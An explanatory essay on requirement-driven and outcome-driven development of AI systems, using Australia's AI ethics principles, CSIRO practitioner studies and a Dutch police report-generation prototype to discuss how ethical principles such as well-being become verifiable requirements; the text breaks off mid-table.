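# Requirement-driven and outcome-driven development of AI systems, and how ethical principles become verifiable

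## Requirements, outputs and outcomes

Requirement-driven and outcome-driven development are two ways of organising software development, including the development of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A requirement-driven team builds to a specification that it and its client agreed beforehand. An outcome-driven team receives a measured result to improve, such as the share of visitors to a website who buy something, and tries different solutions until that result improves. In both cases, the team can tell whether it has succeeded. Governments and companies also want AI systems to follow ethical principles, which are general statements about how such systems ought to treat and affect people, but these principles usually come without a test of whether a system follows them. Turning a principle into something a team can check is a task for requirements engineering, which is the work of finding,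 writing, analysing, checking and maintaining requirements.

### Australia's eight principles

The Australian Government's *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019) contains eight voluntary principles for businesses and public bodies. The first is human, societal and environmental well-being: "Throughout their lifecycle, AI systems should benefit individuals, society and the environment." The next four are human-centred values (respect for human rights, diversity and personal autonomy), fairness (systems are inclusive and accessible and do not discriminate unfairly), privacy protection and security, and reliability and safety (systems operate dependably and in line with their purpose). The last three are transparency and explainability (people can find out when AI significantly affects them or is dealing with them), contestability (people can challenge a system's use or results in a timely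 way) and accountability (identifiable people are responsible for outcomes, and humans can oversee the system).

In October 2025 the government published simpler guidance for industry, with six practices that build on the principles. The eight principles remain in use inside the public service. Federal agencies have until 15 December 2026 to start carrying out impact assessments for AI uses covered by government policy. They can use the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI impact assessment tool*, which follows the eight principles.

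Some of the principles are already close to testable. An inspector can check whether a chatbot discloses that it is software, or count the days between a complaint and a reply. The well-being principle is much harder to test because it specifies no unit of benefit, period or size of effect. A hospital and an advertising firm could both adopt it without changing their software. In its explanatory text, the government broadens the principle further, adding that the benefits should ideally reach all human beings, including future generations, and that organisations should account for good and bad effects outside the organisation.

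### What makes a requirement verifiable

SWEBOK's *Software Requirements*, a chapter in a guide to software engineering's shared knowledge, defines a software requirement as a property that something must have to solve a real-world problem. A system can meet or fail a requirement, which is not true of most principles.

The textbook chapter *Gathering Requirements*, on software that contains machine learning, uses the example of a smartwatch that detects falls. When an older wearer falls over, motion sensors register the movement, and the software classifies it as a fall and calls for help through the wearer's phone. One requirement might be that the watch contacts emergency services if the wearer does not respond to a prompt within 30 seconds. This is a functional requirement because it describes something the system does. Non-functional requirements, which many engineers call quality requirements,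 constrain how well the system does it or at what cost. For the watch, these could require the detector to return its result in under 100 milliseconds, or the set-up to take an average user no more than five minutes with the documentation.

Two engineers could disagree about whether a program satisfies the requirement "The software shall be reliable". SWEBOK contrasts such phrases with quantified ones, such as a probability of fatal error below one in a hundred million during any hour of operation. The quantified version includes an acceptance criterion, which is the measurement, threshold and conditions that decide whether the system passes. To take invented numbers for the watch, "shall detect falls" becomes verifiable by a person or a machine once the team adds that the watch must raise an alert for at least 95 per cent of the falls in a set of 1,000 recordings, all from wearers over 70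 and none used in training.

A project objective has no such criterion. "Help older people live safely at home" is a good purpose and may guide hundreds of decisions, but it doesn't specify what result would count as failure.

### How a system meets its specification while the outcome fails

The 30-second rule and the 95 per cent threshold both concern outputs, meaning what the system itself produces. An outcome is what happens to people, society or the environment once the system is in use. The watch's output is an alert, and the wanted outcome is that help arrives. The alert leads to that outcome only if someone receives it and acts on it. This is a domain assumption, a fact about the world that must hold for a correct output to lead to the wanted outcome.

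The software researchers Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, put this relation into a formula. They write R for the requirement, a state of affairs that the customer wants in the world; S for the specification, the behaviour of the machine at the point where it touches the world; and E for the properties that the environment has regardless of what the machine does. The developer knows R and E and looks for an S such that

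E, S ⊢ R

Domain assumptions and the specification together imply the requirement. "Domain assumption" is a slightly later name for E. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* takes this name from a 1997 paper by the same two researchers.

Their own example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The owner wants entries never to exceed payments. The software has no sensor for entries. It receives a signal when a visitor inserts a coin and another when a visitor pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the mechanism. Two facts about the turnstile close the gap. Every entry follows a push of its own, so entries can never outnumber pushes, and nobody can push a locked barrier. It is therefore enough for the software to keep pushes from outnumbering coins:

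entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins

The specification also relies on hydraulic damping in the turnstile, which guarantees at least 760 milliseconds between one push and the next. The software therefore has up to 760 milliseconds to lock the barrier once the credit runs out. If the damper wears out, software that locks after 700 milliseconds still meets its specification, but a quick visitor can get in without paying.

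The word "requirement" has two senses that are easy to confuse. For Jackson and Zave, a requirement is always about the world, so the R in their formula is the wanted outcome. More commonly, engineers use the word for the individual "shall" statements in a specification, which are about the system. A system can meet every requirement in this second sense without producing the wanted outcome.

For the watch, R is that a person who has fallen gets help. S is that the watch sends an alert 30 seconds after detecting a fall unless the wearer cancels it. E includes the assumptions that the wearer charges the watch and keeps it on, the phone has a signal, the contact details are right, and someone answers and comes. If the watch sends the alert on time to the wearer's daughter but her phone is off, it satisfies S, but nobody comes to help.

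The system can also fail for other reasons. The developers may have got R wrong, for instance by forgetting that an ambulance should not drive to the wearer's home when the fall happened in a park. They may have left the cancel button out of S. Or the code may depart from S, say by crashing on the extreme sensor readings of an unusually hard fall. *Gathering Requirements* treats wrong assumptions as the more pressing problem in nearly all discussions of safety, security and fairness, partly because engineers already have plenty of tools for finding coding mistakes. The chapter offers no figures for this, but it does give an example. On some Airbus aircraft, software blocked the thrust reversers (which slow a plane after landing) unless each landing gear carried at least 6.3 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The designers assumed those conditions reliably showed that the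 plane was on the ground. When Lufthansa flight 2904 landed in Warsaw in 1993, water on the runway kept the wheels from spinning up, and wind kept the weight off one landing gear. The software blocked the reversers for several seconds after landing, as specified, and the plane overran the runway.

An assumption can also hold in one place and fail in another. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, describes a door that opens to a valid password. In an office where staff keep their passwords to themselves, the door admits only authorised people. In a care home where residents share their passwords because they cannot remember them, the door also admits unauthorised people, even though its software is still correct.

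Machine learning adds a difficulty because the specification of a learned component is usually statistical. Heyn (2021), in *Requirement Engineering Challenges for AI-intense Systems Development*, observes that an object recognition component can deliver the promised accuracy and still miss objects or report ones that are not there. Under the invented threshold above, the watch could miss 50 falls in 1,000 and still pass. Accuracy also depends on context. Heyn gives the example of a sensor that recognises dangerous electric arcs in a switchboard. Earlier test results no longer guarantee adequate detection once the components age or an engineer installs an identical sensor in a switchboard with different loads. Similarly, if the watch's detector were trained and tested on falls in senior homes, the results would not guarantee adequate detection for people with thick carpets.

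Engineers therefore separate verification from validation. NASA defines verification as showing that a product meets each "shall" statement, and validation as showing that it accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. Replaying recorded falls and timing the alerts is verification. Validation would mean giving the watch to older people in their own homes, for long enough that some of them fall, and finding out whether anyone came to help. Easterbrook defines the terms slightly differently. He includes in verification the logical check that the specification and domain properties together yield the requirement, and he describes validation as checking whether the developers found all the relevant requirements and domain properties. Under either definition, a product can pass every verification check without anyone having looked at the outcome.

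### Three approaches to development

Teams differ in which of these they fix at the start. *It Takes Three to Tango*, a 2018 workshop paper by Bosch, Olsson and Crnkovic, distinguishes requirement-driven, outcome/data-driven and AI-driven development.

Requirement-driven development means building software to specification. Product managers collect and write the requirements, and the development team delivers what they describe. Bosch and colleagues recommend it for functions that are already well understood, specifically regulatory features, features that match what competitors offer, and commodity features. It also suits products that should last a long time and change little. The companies they studied reported several weaknesses. The assumption people question most is that a team can identify what customers need before development starts. Interviews and focus groups tend to show what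 customers say they want, which may differ from what they do, and they miss needs that nobody can put into words. The data are also limited and mostly qualitative, so they are hard to generalise to a large group of customers.

In outcome/data-driven development, the team receives a quantitative target and tries different solutions to improve it. This approach suits hypotheses about what customers value, new features that customers will use often, and innovation where nobody yet knows the right solution. The main method is the A/B test, in which a company gives version A of a feature to one group of users and version B to another, usually assigning people at random. It then compares the groups on a criterion chosen in advance, such as click rate, time to complete a task, or conversion rate (the share of visitors who take a desired step, such as buying). Statistical analysis shows whether the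 difference is bigger than chance would readily produce. Some of the online companies in the study ran hundreds of these tests in parallel.

Companies told Bosch and colleagues that they found it difficult to agree on which metrics to optimise and how to judge an experiment's success, and that poor evaluation criteria could make the results untrustworthy. Experiments also tended to produce small improvements to existing features and had little influence on big decisions such as a redesign or a new product.

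The watch shows why the choice of metric is so delicate. Suppose its makers want fewer needless emergency calls, and they test two versions of the screen that appears after a suspected fall. They keep the version that leads to fewer calls. The number of calls is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the makers really want. But as *Gathering Requirements* points out, people who feel embarrassed about a fall may tell the watch that they did not fall. Their calls drop out of the count along with the false alarms, and the version with the better number may be the one that leaves more people on the floor. (Social media companies have met the same trouble with engagement metrics, on a vastly larger scale.)

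In AI-driven development, the third approach, a company uses a large data set to train a component that acts on new inputs. The paper's examples are object recognition in autonomous cars, speech recognition and sales forecasting. The approach makes sense where prediction errors matter most, where there are very many data points, or where there are too many alternatives for people to work through by hand. Organisations struggle with it when they lack the infrastructure for experiments, the resources to handle large data sets or a culture in which different specialists work together. In 2018 Bosch and colleagues also found no systematic, repeatable method for creating and maintaining such systems. The category is a little dated, since many teams now start from a general-purpose model that another company trained, but the distinction between specifying a behaviour and learning it from data still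 holds.

A single product can use all three approaches. The watch's makers would train the fall detector on sensor data, compare versions of the confirmation screen in A/B tests, and write down the 30-second rule as a requirement. In *Increasing Diversity in Software Product Planning and Development Approaches*, the consultant Kittlaus recommends using different approaches in parallel for different parts of a product. He also objects to the label "outcome-driven", because outcomes can guide a requirement-driven team's decisions too, and prefers "data-analysis-driven". This seems right to me, and proponents of either camp would have to concede that requirement-driven and outcome-driven teams differ less in whether they care about results than in when they commit to a solution.

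Bosch and colleagues based the framework on long collaborations with companies. From 2011 they worked with large makers of embedded systems, meaning software inside physical products such as vehicles and telecom equipment, and from 2015 with online businesses in games, payments, streaming, travel and search. They looked for recurring concepts in hundreds of pages of interview transcripts, about as many pages of meeting and workshop notes, and thousands of emails. This is good evidence that the three approaches exist and that practitioners complain about them in these ways. The evidence for the advice on when to use each approach is weaker, because the researchers generalised it from the cases and left further validation to future work. They report that companies often waste effort by sticking to requirements where another approach would serve them better, but they did not run comparable projects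 under different approaches and measure the difference. The paper does not discuss ethical requirements.

### Where well-being fits

Requirement-driven development suits ethical rules with definite content, just as it suits regulatory features. A product either complies with a data retention limit or does not, and a company has no reason to run an A/B test to decide whether to comply. The well-being principle, however, describes an outcome.

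A team that tries to write wearers' well-being as a requirement can specify the alert and perhaps sign a contract with a call centre, but whether wearers end up better off also depends on neighbours, ambulances and the wearers themselves, which the team does not control. Outcomes can still be specified. One of the quantified requirements in SWEBOK is that software must increase a call centre's throughput by 20 per cent, even though throughput also depends on the telephone system and the human operators. A client can demand this because throughput has an obvious unit and someone can measure it before and after. Well-being has no such obvious unit, so someone first has to choose one and defend the choice.

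An outcome-driven team given the principle faces the same question in another form, since it needs a number to improve and any number will be a proxy. The data that companies collect also mostly record what users do, but the principle extends to society and the environment, including people who never use the product. Some effects take years to appear. If experiments mostly support small adjustments to features, they will not help much with the largest ethical decision, whether to build the system at all.

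Australian guidance for governments, by contrast, relies mostly on what requirements engineering calls process requirements, which constrain how people develop a system but leave open what it must achieve. To apply the well-being principle, the Department of Finance tells governments to document a system's purpose and the outcomes they expect for people, society and the environment, consider non-AI alternatives, consult affected groups, and assess whether the likely benefits outweigh the risks. An auditor can verify that the documents exist. Under a separate heading, on reliability, the department also calls for continuous monitoring of effects on people, society and the environment, but it sets no level at which a system would fail.

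The Digital Transformation Agency's assessment tool comes closer to an acceptance criterion because it contains a decision rule. If officials rate every inherent risk of a proposed use as low, they can seek approval to stop after the first four sections. If they rate any risk as medium or high, they must complete eight more. They must also revalidate the assessment if the use changes materially. But the rule depends on an official's rating of risk, and a low risk of harm is not evidence of benefit. Officials can follow the whole procedure properly while the system's contribution to well-being remains a project goal, as it does in the work of many research teams.

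## How research teams left well-being as a project goal

In 2021, researchers at the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO), Australia's national science agency, published two papers on how its AI developers dealt with the Australian principles. One looks back at a farming project, and the other reports interviews with 21 scientists and engineers. Four people worked on both papers, so the papers share a point of view.

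### A crop forecast with detailed privacy measures

The farming project is the worked example in *AI and Ethics*, a book chapter by Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021). A technical team used machine learning to predict crop yields. An earlier model, which relied on explicit domain knowledge, was already part of a commercial software product. The new model was trained on commercial satellite data and on records held by different farms. It had to predict yields in the regions those records came from and in significantly different ones.

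The project had three kinds of stakeholder: farmers who contributed data, farmers who used the forecasts, and the technical team, which built the system and coordinated its training. Because individual farmers owned much of the data, the team chose federated learning, which trains a model without moving the data. A local server trained a copy of the model on a contributor's own records, then sent an encrypted update to be combined with updates from other farms into one global model, which farmers used for their forecasts. Federated learning also helped with the problem that records from one farm are not a random sample of conditions on another.

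The team also treated the farmers' personal details and the farms' confidential information as needing protection, and it worked out what harm a leak could do. Farmers found the encryption and the privacy guarantees hard to follow, but they trusted the team and were reassured that their data never left the local server. Contributors could withdraw at any time and have their data deleted, although the model already trained on that data would not change straight away.

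For fairness, the team looked for hidden variables that might stand in for sensitive ones and lead to different predicted yields. It separated wheat from barley and split the data by paddock and by region. Two team members built fairness-aware models in parallel as an extra safeguard.

Well-being got much less. Zhu and colleagues report that its requirements were "specified as high-level goals, not quantifiable metrics". The team considered positive effects for the project itself but not wider issues outside it. It thought about how somebody might misuse the farmers' data, but not about how somebody might misuse the predictions. (A grain trader who knew a district's harvest months ahead, for example, could use that knowledge when bargaining with its farmers.)

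The chapter gives no numerical thresholds for privacy or fairness either, so the lack of thresholds alone doesn't explain the contrast with well-being. It matters more whether anyone could have detected a failure. An engineer could inspect the network traffic to see whether raw farm records were leaving the local server. But the team had never settled what a failure to improve well-being would look like, so no inspection could have shown one.

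In their framework, Zhu and colleagues recommend well-being metrics, with continuous monitoring after deployment, but they name no metric for crops. They define trustworthiness with respect to well-being by whether the team captured stakeholders' requirements accurately and completely, and whether it made trade-offs in an informed and consultative way. A team could do both and still produce no benefit. They also concede that it is hard to judge whether a system adequately fulfils the well-being principle.

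The chapter's evidence is a single case, to which the researchers applied their framework retrospectively. Their admission that well-being had no metrics is credible because it reflects poorly on the project. But they don't report whether the farmers or the land did better, so the case shows only that the project had no test for well-being and leaves open whether they benefited.

### What 21 interviews can support

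The second account, *Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), draws on interviews with 21 CSIRO staff between February and April 2021. The researchers recruited participants by email and through recommendations from earlier participants, and stopped when interviews no longer added new perspectives. Ten participants worked mainly in computer science, six in health and biosecurity, and five in land and water. Twelve led a team or a group. Three interviewers, with backgrounds in machine learning, software engineering and AI ethics, conducted the interviews, which lasted 22 to 59 minutes. Each participant received a summary of the eight principles before the interview, and the researchers later sorted the transcripts under those principles.

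Reliability and safety came up in 19 of the 21 interviews, transparency and explainability in 18, privacy and security in 17, and accountability in 13. Well-being came up in 11, fairness in 10, contestability in 8, and human-centred values in 3.

*AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021) reports the same interviews more fully and explains how they were conducted. The interviewers first drew out the three or four principles that each participant found most pertinent to their work, then asked how those principles had arisen and what the participant had done about them, before moving on to other topics. The counts therefore show which principles people connected with their work. They don't show which ones a project met, or whether anyone had written them down, so they aren't evidence that about half of CSIRO's projects had achieved well-being. A third paper,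 *Towards Implementing Responsible AI* (2022), also draws on 21 CSIRO interviews with the same range of lengths, so it probably adds no independent evidence.

In the sixth of their 13 findings, Lu and colleagues conclude that teams either omit responsible AI requirements or mostly state them as high-level objectives. They want teams to specify these requirements verifiably, both as expected system outputs and as outcomes such as benefits, and to extend requirements engineering methods to cover ethical aspects.

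The paper illustrates this finding with one quotation from a participant, who described how a project leader might frame a project as improving yield forecasts for a species of grass and added, "You do feel good about working on projects that provide environmental benefit." Such an objective motivates people, but it leaves out every step between a better forecast and a better environment. Somebody has to act differently because of the forecast, and the new action has to save some water, soil or fertiliser. In Jackson and Zave's terms, these are unstated domain assumptions.

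One quotation can't establish how common this is, and Lu and colleagues word their finding more strongly than the paragraph that introduces it. In that paragraph, they write that teams sometimes omitted some principles, such as well-being, or left them as project objectives. The finding covers responsible AI requirements in general and replaces "sometimes" with "mostly". But in other interviews, one participant talked about aggregating data so that nobody could identify individuals, and another wanted monitoring that would warn an organisation when a measured value was rising towards its threshold, which is close to an acceptance criterion. The interviews support the narrower claim that well-being sometimes stayed a project objective at CSIRO while developers wrote or discussed more definite requirements for privacy.

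The two accounts may describe the same case. Wheat and barley are grasses, both projects forecast yields, and neither paper specifies whether the participant was talking about the crop project. *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) repeats the finding as a general description of practice. The researchers reviewed 159 studies for that paper, but they included only studies that offered concrete solutions, which is a poor way to find out what ordinary teams do.

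The interviews suggest why a research team might stop at outputs. Sanderson and colleagues report that one participant's system worked as specified, giving recommendations based on criteria agreed with the client, but the client ignored the recommendations and decided on other criteria. Another participant said that whether a system still works in ten years is "not under our control" and that developers shouldn't really care about it. That is harsh, but a scientist who hands over a model and moves on to the next project often has no means of following up.

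Lu and colleagues' fourth finding is that developing AI systems "requires seamless integration" of requirement-driven and outcome-driven development. They support it with two quotations. One is the remark about aggregating data, which is their example of a requirement. In the other, a participant describes continually evaluating a model's performance, finding what is missing, going back to the data and refining the model. Neither speaker asks for the two forms of development to be integrated, so the recommendation is the researchers' own.

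The second quotation also fits the term "outcome-driven" poorly. Lu and colleagues take the term from a 2019 paper by Bosch and colleagues, where it implied a quantitative target. The CSIRO participant describes iterating on a model to improve an output, such as accuracy. A team could repeat this process for years without learning whether any farm was better off. This matters for the recommendation, because adding iteration to a specification does nothing for well-being unless somebody has chosen an outcome to iterate towards.

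### Two remedies and a missing procedure

CSIRO turned its findings into design patterns, which are reusable solutions to recurring problems in software development. Its *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* collects dozens of them for organisations, development processes and products. Two of the patterns directly address how to turn a principle into a test.

CSIRO's *Verifiable RAI Requirement* (RAI stands for responsible AI) advises teams to derive requirements from the principles, fit them to the particular system, and give each one an acceptance criterion. If nobody can determine whether the system meets a requirement, the team should have it "revised or removed" from the specification. CSIRO had already given this rule in a 2022 survey paper, *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, and kept it in the later web version of the same name.

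There is a decent case for the rule. Leaving "the system shall benefit society" out of a specification is at least honest, because nobody can keep that promise. It also gives the client and the developer one less thing to argue about at delivery.

But the rule treats revising and removing as equally acceptable, and removing is much easier, because revising a well-being requirement means choosing a measure, defending it to the people affected and paying someone to collect the data. A busy team could follow the advice exactly and end up with a specification in which every requirement is verifiable and none concerns well-being. Another CSIRO pattern has teams monitor a running system against its requirements, so the team would not be checking the removed requirement in operation either. CSIRO acknowledges that the pattern is hard to use for intangible principles and gives human-centred values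 as an example. The "known uses" it lists are based on the two 2021 papers by Zhu and Lu and their colleagues, and neither describes a team that wrote a verifiable well-being requirement.

Zhu and colleagues give different advice for the same difficulty. They would concentrate on mechanisms in the product when people can define and quantify a principle, and on the development process when people can't easily do so. For well-being, their process mechanisms include engaging stakeholders, setting up independent boards and agreeing on a procedure for resolving conflicts. These allow a team to keep pursuing well-being without a way to measure it. The process can also matter in its own right. One of Sanderson and colleagues' participants, who worked with Indigenous collaborators, reported their view that "we have to benefit from the process, not just the outcome". The collaborators counted the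 digital skills they gained as part of what the project owed them.

Process measures have the same weakness here as in the government guidance, because an auditor can confirm that a board met four times without learning anything about the farms. The two pieces of advice work better together. A team that can't yet write a well-being requirement could instead write a process requirement that makes the team decide what to measure, for example that the farmers and the team must agree on one measure of benefit before the second season and publish the result after it. An auditor can check whether they did so, and the principle stays in the specification. This would also suit the milder advice in the 2022 roadmap, where Lu and colleagues recommend making ethical requirements measurable "judiciously".

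The second pattern should be more useful here because it is about outcomes. CSIRO's *Integration of requirement-driven and outcome-driven development* names one benefit, reduced ethical risk from explicitly targeting ethical outcomes and "not just requirements", and one drawback, the extra effort of a more complex process. It gives no steps. In the 2021 paper, Lu and colleagues name a mechanism, ethical requirement tracing. Their roadmap describes tracing as linking each requirement back to the stakeholders it came from and forward to the design, the code and the test cases. This is useful, but tracing a well-being requirement would have to continue past the test cases to the system's use in the field. The 2021 paper lists Bosch's framework and two software tools for running machine-learning pipelines as known uses of the pattern, and the 2022 survey paper does not include it among its process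 patterns.

These papers use the word "outcome" differently, which is part of the problem. In the 2021 interview study, validating outcomes means asking whether a system provided the intended benefits and behaved appropriately, rather than checking outputs such as accuracy. The 2022 survey paper's example of an outcome is the path a navigation system recommends, which is an output. A team that monitored recommended paths could reasonably believe it was following CSIRO's advice on outcomes, but it would learn nothing about what happened to the travellers.

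A workable procedure comes from outside CSIRO. In a December column, Bosch (2022) recommends treating each requirement as a hypothesis, quantifying the intended outcome, and then developing the requirement in steps while gathering evidence for or against the hypothesis.

### The crop objective as two requirements

Suppose, for example, that the crop project's objective was to improve yield forecasts for the benefit of farmers and the environment. The environment could plausibly benefit because farmers who expect a poor harvest can apply less nitrogen fertiliser, so less of it washes into rivers. The table turns the objective into one output requirement and one outcome requirement. The dates, thresholds and sample sizes are invented.

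| | Output requirement | Outcome requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | By 31 July, the system forecasts the wheat yield of each paddock. | Farms that receive forecasts use less nitrogen fertiliser per tonne of wheat harvested. |
| Threshold | At least 80 per cent of forecasts fall within 20 per cent of the actual yield, and at least 70 per cent do so in every region. | Use is at least 5 per cent lower than on comparison farms, and average yield per hectare is no more than 2 per cent lower. |
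| Conditions | 500 paddocks in five regions, two of which supplied no training data | 200 volunteer farms over two seasons, half of them chosen at random to receive forecasts |
| Evidence | Harvest records | Fertiliser and harvest records |

The output requirement is an ordinary engineering requirement that the team can test on past seasons before any farmer sees a forecast. The regional minimum stops good results in one district from hiding bad ones in another.

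The outcome requirement depends on facts that the team doesn't control. Farmers must read the forecast, believe it and still have time to change their plans. If most of them bought and spread their fertiliser in May, the system could pass the first test and fail the second. Under Bosch's procedure, the team would then go back and change the requirement, perhaps by asking for a rougher forecast in April.

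The table uses fertiliser per tonne of grain because a requirement based on kilograms per hectare would penalise a farmer who sensibly applied more nitrogen in a good year. This measure is still a proxy. A farm can improve its figure for two seasons by cutting fertiliser and using up the nitrogen already in its soil, but this would cause problems in the third. The measure also doesn't cover farmers' incomes, water use or wildlife. A team would have to defend the choice to the farmers and to people downstream, and might well add a second measure.

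Checking the outcome would also have immediately conflicted with privacy in the original project. The check requires fertiliser and harvest records, but the team had chosen federated learning so that farm data could stay on local servers. Zhu and colleagues report that farmers had very little trust in third parties who might use their data, even when those parties claimed to be improving well-being. One solution would be for each local server to calculate the farm's ratio and send only that number.

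A two-season trial on 200 farms might cost more than the model did, so a small research team could reasonably decide it can't afford one. It could then commit to the output requirement, report the forecasts' accuracy and stop claiming an environmental benefit it hasn't measured.

### What practitioner studies have found since

The CSIRO interviews are more than five years old, and most participants were researchers on research projects. Later studies cover more people and companies, but few include questions about well-being itself.

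The broadest is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 empirical studies of industry practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners have become more aware of responsible AI, companies have made the work more professional and routine, and more teams use toolkits, guidelines and documentation. But practitioners still often lack training and organisational support, and the available tools often don't fit a particular application or stage of development. They call for a move away from isolated tools and compliance documents that mainly assess model outputs, which is close to the CSIRO complaint. The evidence is skewed, though, because most of the studies relied on interviews, only two ran controlled experiments, and 130 included participants from the United States. The review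 also left out studies that covered only public-sector developers or academic researchers, so it can't show whether places like CSIRO have changed.

In a smaller study, *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*, Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven practitioners, surveyed 51 and checked the results with four industry experts. They conclude that organisations still don't do enough to apply ethical guidelines in day-to-day work. Two-thirds of the survey respondents rated collaboration between disciplines as important or extremely critical for responsible AI, yet around 30 per cent never worked with experts in fields such as ethics, sociology or law, and only about 4 per cent always did. A team made up entirely of programmers is poorly equipped to choose a measure of well-being. However, the study used a convenience sample,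 and about half the respondents worked in software development rather than AI. Many were also fairly satisfied with how their organisations made decisions.

Principles that look easier to specify than well-being still cause difficulty. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (2025) leaves open how to turn fairness from an abstract principle into an actionable specification, a topic for future research. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026) reports early results from a study at Daimler Truck, undertaken because practitioners get little support for building explainability into requirements. Eight practitioners applied established requirements engineering practices to a real-world scenario. If teams still struggle with fairness, for which researchers have proposed many statistical definitions, they are unlikely to have worked out how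 to specify well-being.

The most direct recent evidence on the eight Australian principles comes from the files of standing instructions that developers often keep for AI coding agents, which are programs that write and change software. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) collected 40,079 of these files from 8,893 public software projects and used two language models, checked against human judgements, to find statements that matched a principle. Accountability appeared in 20.6 per cent of the files, transparency in 16.0 per cent and privacy in 15.1 per cent. Well-being came last, at 0.6 per cent, or roughly 240 files. The classifier was less reliable for well-being than for most of the other principles, but no plausible error rate would make well-being common in these files.

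These files mostly contain instructions for how an agent should work, not project requirements, and developers of a tool that converts date formats have little reason to mention society in them. Gao and colleagues also didn't test whether agents obey the instructions. But the files do show how developers turn a principle into concrete rules. The researchers read 68 of the well-being files closely. The most common theme was care for the project's own community (37 per cent of the files), followed by limiting environmental impact and financial costs (29 per cent), preventing harm to society (22 per cent) and supporting users' well-being (18 per cent).

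Fairness narrowed even more. In the 93 fairness files that Gao and colleagues analysed, developers asked for translations, keyboard navigation and text that non-experts could follow, and several of these rules were easy to check. None of the files mentioned unfair discrimination or bias, which the Australian principle covers explicitly. The rule "revised or removed" carries a similar risk, because a team may reduce a broad principle to the part that is easiest to test and lose the rest without deciding to remove it.

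Australian government guidance also relies mostly on process. Under it, a federal agency could take on the crop project today without deciding in advance how small a benefit would count as failure.

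## Eliciting ethical requirements for a police report tool

An acceptance criterion is useful only once a team has a requirement to attach it to. Elicitation is the work of finding requirements, and much of it is talking to the people who will use, run or pay for a system. These conversations can easily miss ethical requirements, because interviewees tend to describe the tasks they want done, and the people a system could harm are often not its users.

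The Netherlands Police has a prototype, Police2Report, that uses generative AI to turn the transcript of an audio recording into a police report, so that officers spend less time on paperwork. Prosecutors and judges may later rely on that report. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) lists report generation among the police uses of language models and identifies 17 risks of such tools. More of these risks concern the tools' outputs than their inputs, their evaluation or the engineering around them.

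### Interviews built around a prototype

Researchers at Utrecht University used Police2Report to try out PRE4AIM, a method for eliciting requirements while a prototype is being developed. *Requirements Elicitation for Prototype-driven AI Engineering* (Van Vliet, Westerkamp et al., 2025) bases the method on literature about why AI projects fail, including CSIRO's complaint that teams omit ethical requirements or leave them vague.

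The team first lists the relevant perspectives, such as those of users, lawyers and engineers, and finds someone to represent each. It then interviews them in three phases. In the first, it asks those responsible for the project's business value what they need and what worries them. In the second, it takes their answers to other stakeholders, who point out obstacles and opportunities. In the third, it looks for solutions. Every interview starts with the person's background, continues with questions written for that person's perspective, and ends with a full demonstration of the current prototype. The developers can then improve the prototype and repeat the process.

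At the Netherlands Police, the researchers conducted nine interviews with ten people. They spoke to an interrogator, an implementation manager, two software architects, a data scientist, a co-founder of an outside company, and specialists in ethics, law, AI safety and responsible AI. The ethics and legal advisers shared an interview.

The first phase produced 23 requirements. Nine described functions, four concerned performance, eight concerned other qualities and two were constraints. The researchers took 18 of them into the later phases. The paper prints three:

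- The system should be able to include timelines and links to the original recordings in the report.
- The output should be accurate, meaning correct in context and in line with users' expectations.
- The user should have control over the output.

In the later phases, participants discussing user control named privacy, bias and intellectual property rules as obstacles, and worried that officers who relied on the software would lose skills or become lazy. They suggested making the officer correct the draft as part of quality control. They also wanted hidden checks on whether officers use the system as intended. For example, a check could plant a mistake in a draft and record whether the officer fixes it.

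This is more specific than a principle, but only the requirement for links is close to verifiable, because an inspector can open a report and look for them. "Correct in context" has no measurement or threshold. One proposed solution was to run benchmark tests, but the paper gives no pass mark. The ethical concerns are even less verifiable, because the method records bias and loss of skill as obstacles rather than as requirements the system could fail to meet. A second round could fix this by requiring, for example, that officers who have used the tool for six months still find as many planted errors as they did at the start.

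### What the prototype added

Van Vliet and colleagues name two main barriers. Nobody knew whether a generated report would be valid in the later stages of a criminal case, and the prototype sent data directly to a third party, which was not allowed.

The data flow problem is the one ordinary interviews were most likely to miss, since an imagined tool has no data flow for a lawyer to object to. But the study can't show that the prototype was needed to find it. Every interview included the demonstration, so there is no comparison group, and a lawyer might have spotted the same problem in a diagram of the software. A fairer test would be to show the prototype to half the interviewees, give the others a written description, and compare the resulting requirements.

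Showing people a working prototype also has a drawback, because it encourages them to suggest improvements rather than ask whether the police should have the tool. PRE4AIM's interviews produce requirements, obstacles, opportunities and solutions, and a recommendation to stop developing the tool would not fit well into any of these categories.

The researchers completed only one round, and they concede that the participants' extensive knowledge may explain how useful the results were. Nobody checked a second prototype against the 23 requirements. The study also didn't measure whether the tool saves time, which is its main purpose. Officers have to check each draft, which reduces any saving. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, quote a question about automated transcription from a UK workshop: "how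 much time is being saved if everything is being checked over?" *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a paper on police AI, cites an article by Adams and colleagues whose title includes the claim that AI "does not improve police report writing speed". A different tool might do better, but the time saving is a domain assumption that somebody has to test.

Dutch police officers have had another generative tool since May 2026, an in-house chatbot that helps them rewrite and summarise text, according to the Algorithm Register's *Police GPT* (2026). The entry lists an "ethics quickscan" among its assessments.

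### Three other techniques applied to the same tool

The report tool might attribute a statement to a witness who did not make it. The table shows the PRE4AIM results relevant to this risk and what three other techniques might produce. Only the PRE4AIM row comes from a real project.

| Technique | Result for the police report tool |
|---|---|
| PRE4AIM | **Requirement:** the report can include links to the original recordings. **Possible solution:** a knowledge graph (a structured map of facts and how they connect) that lets readers trace statements to their sources. |
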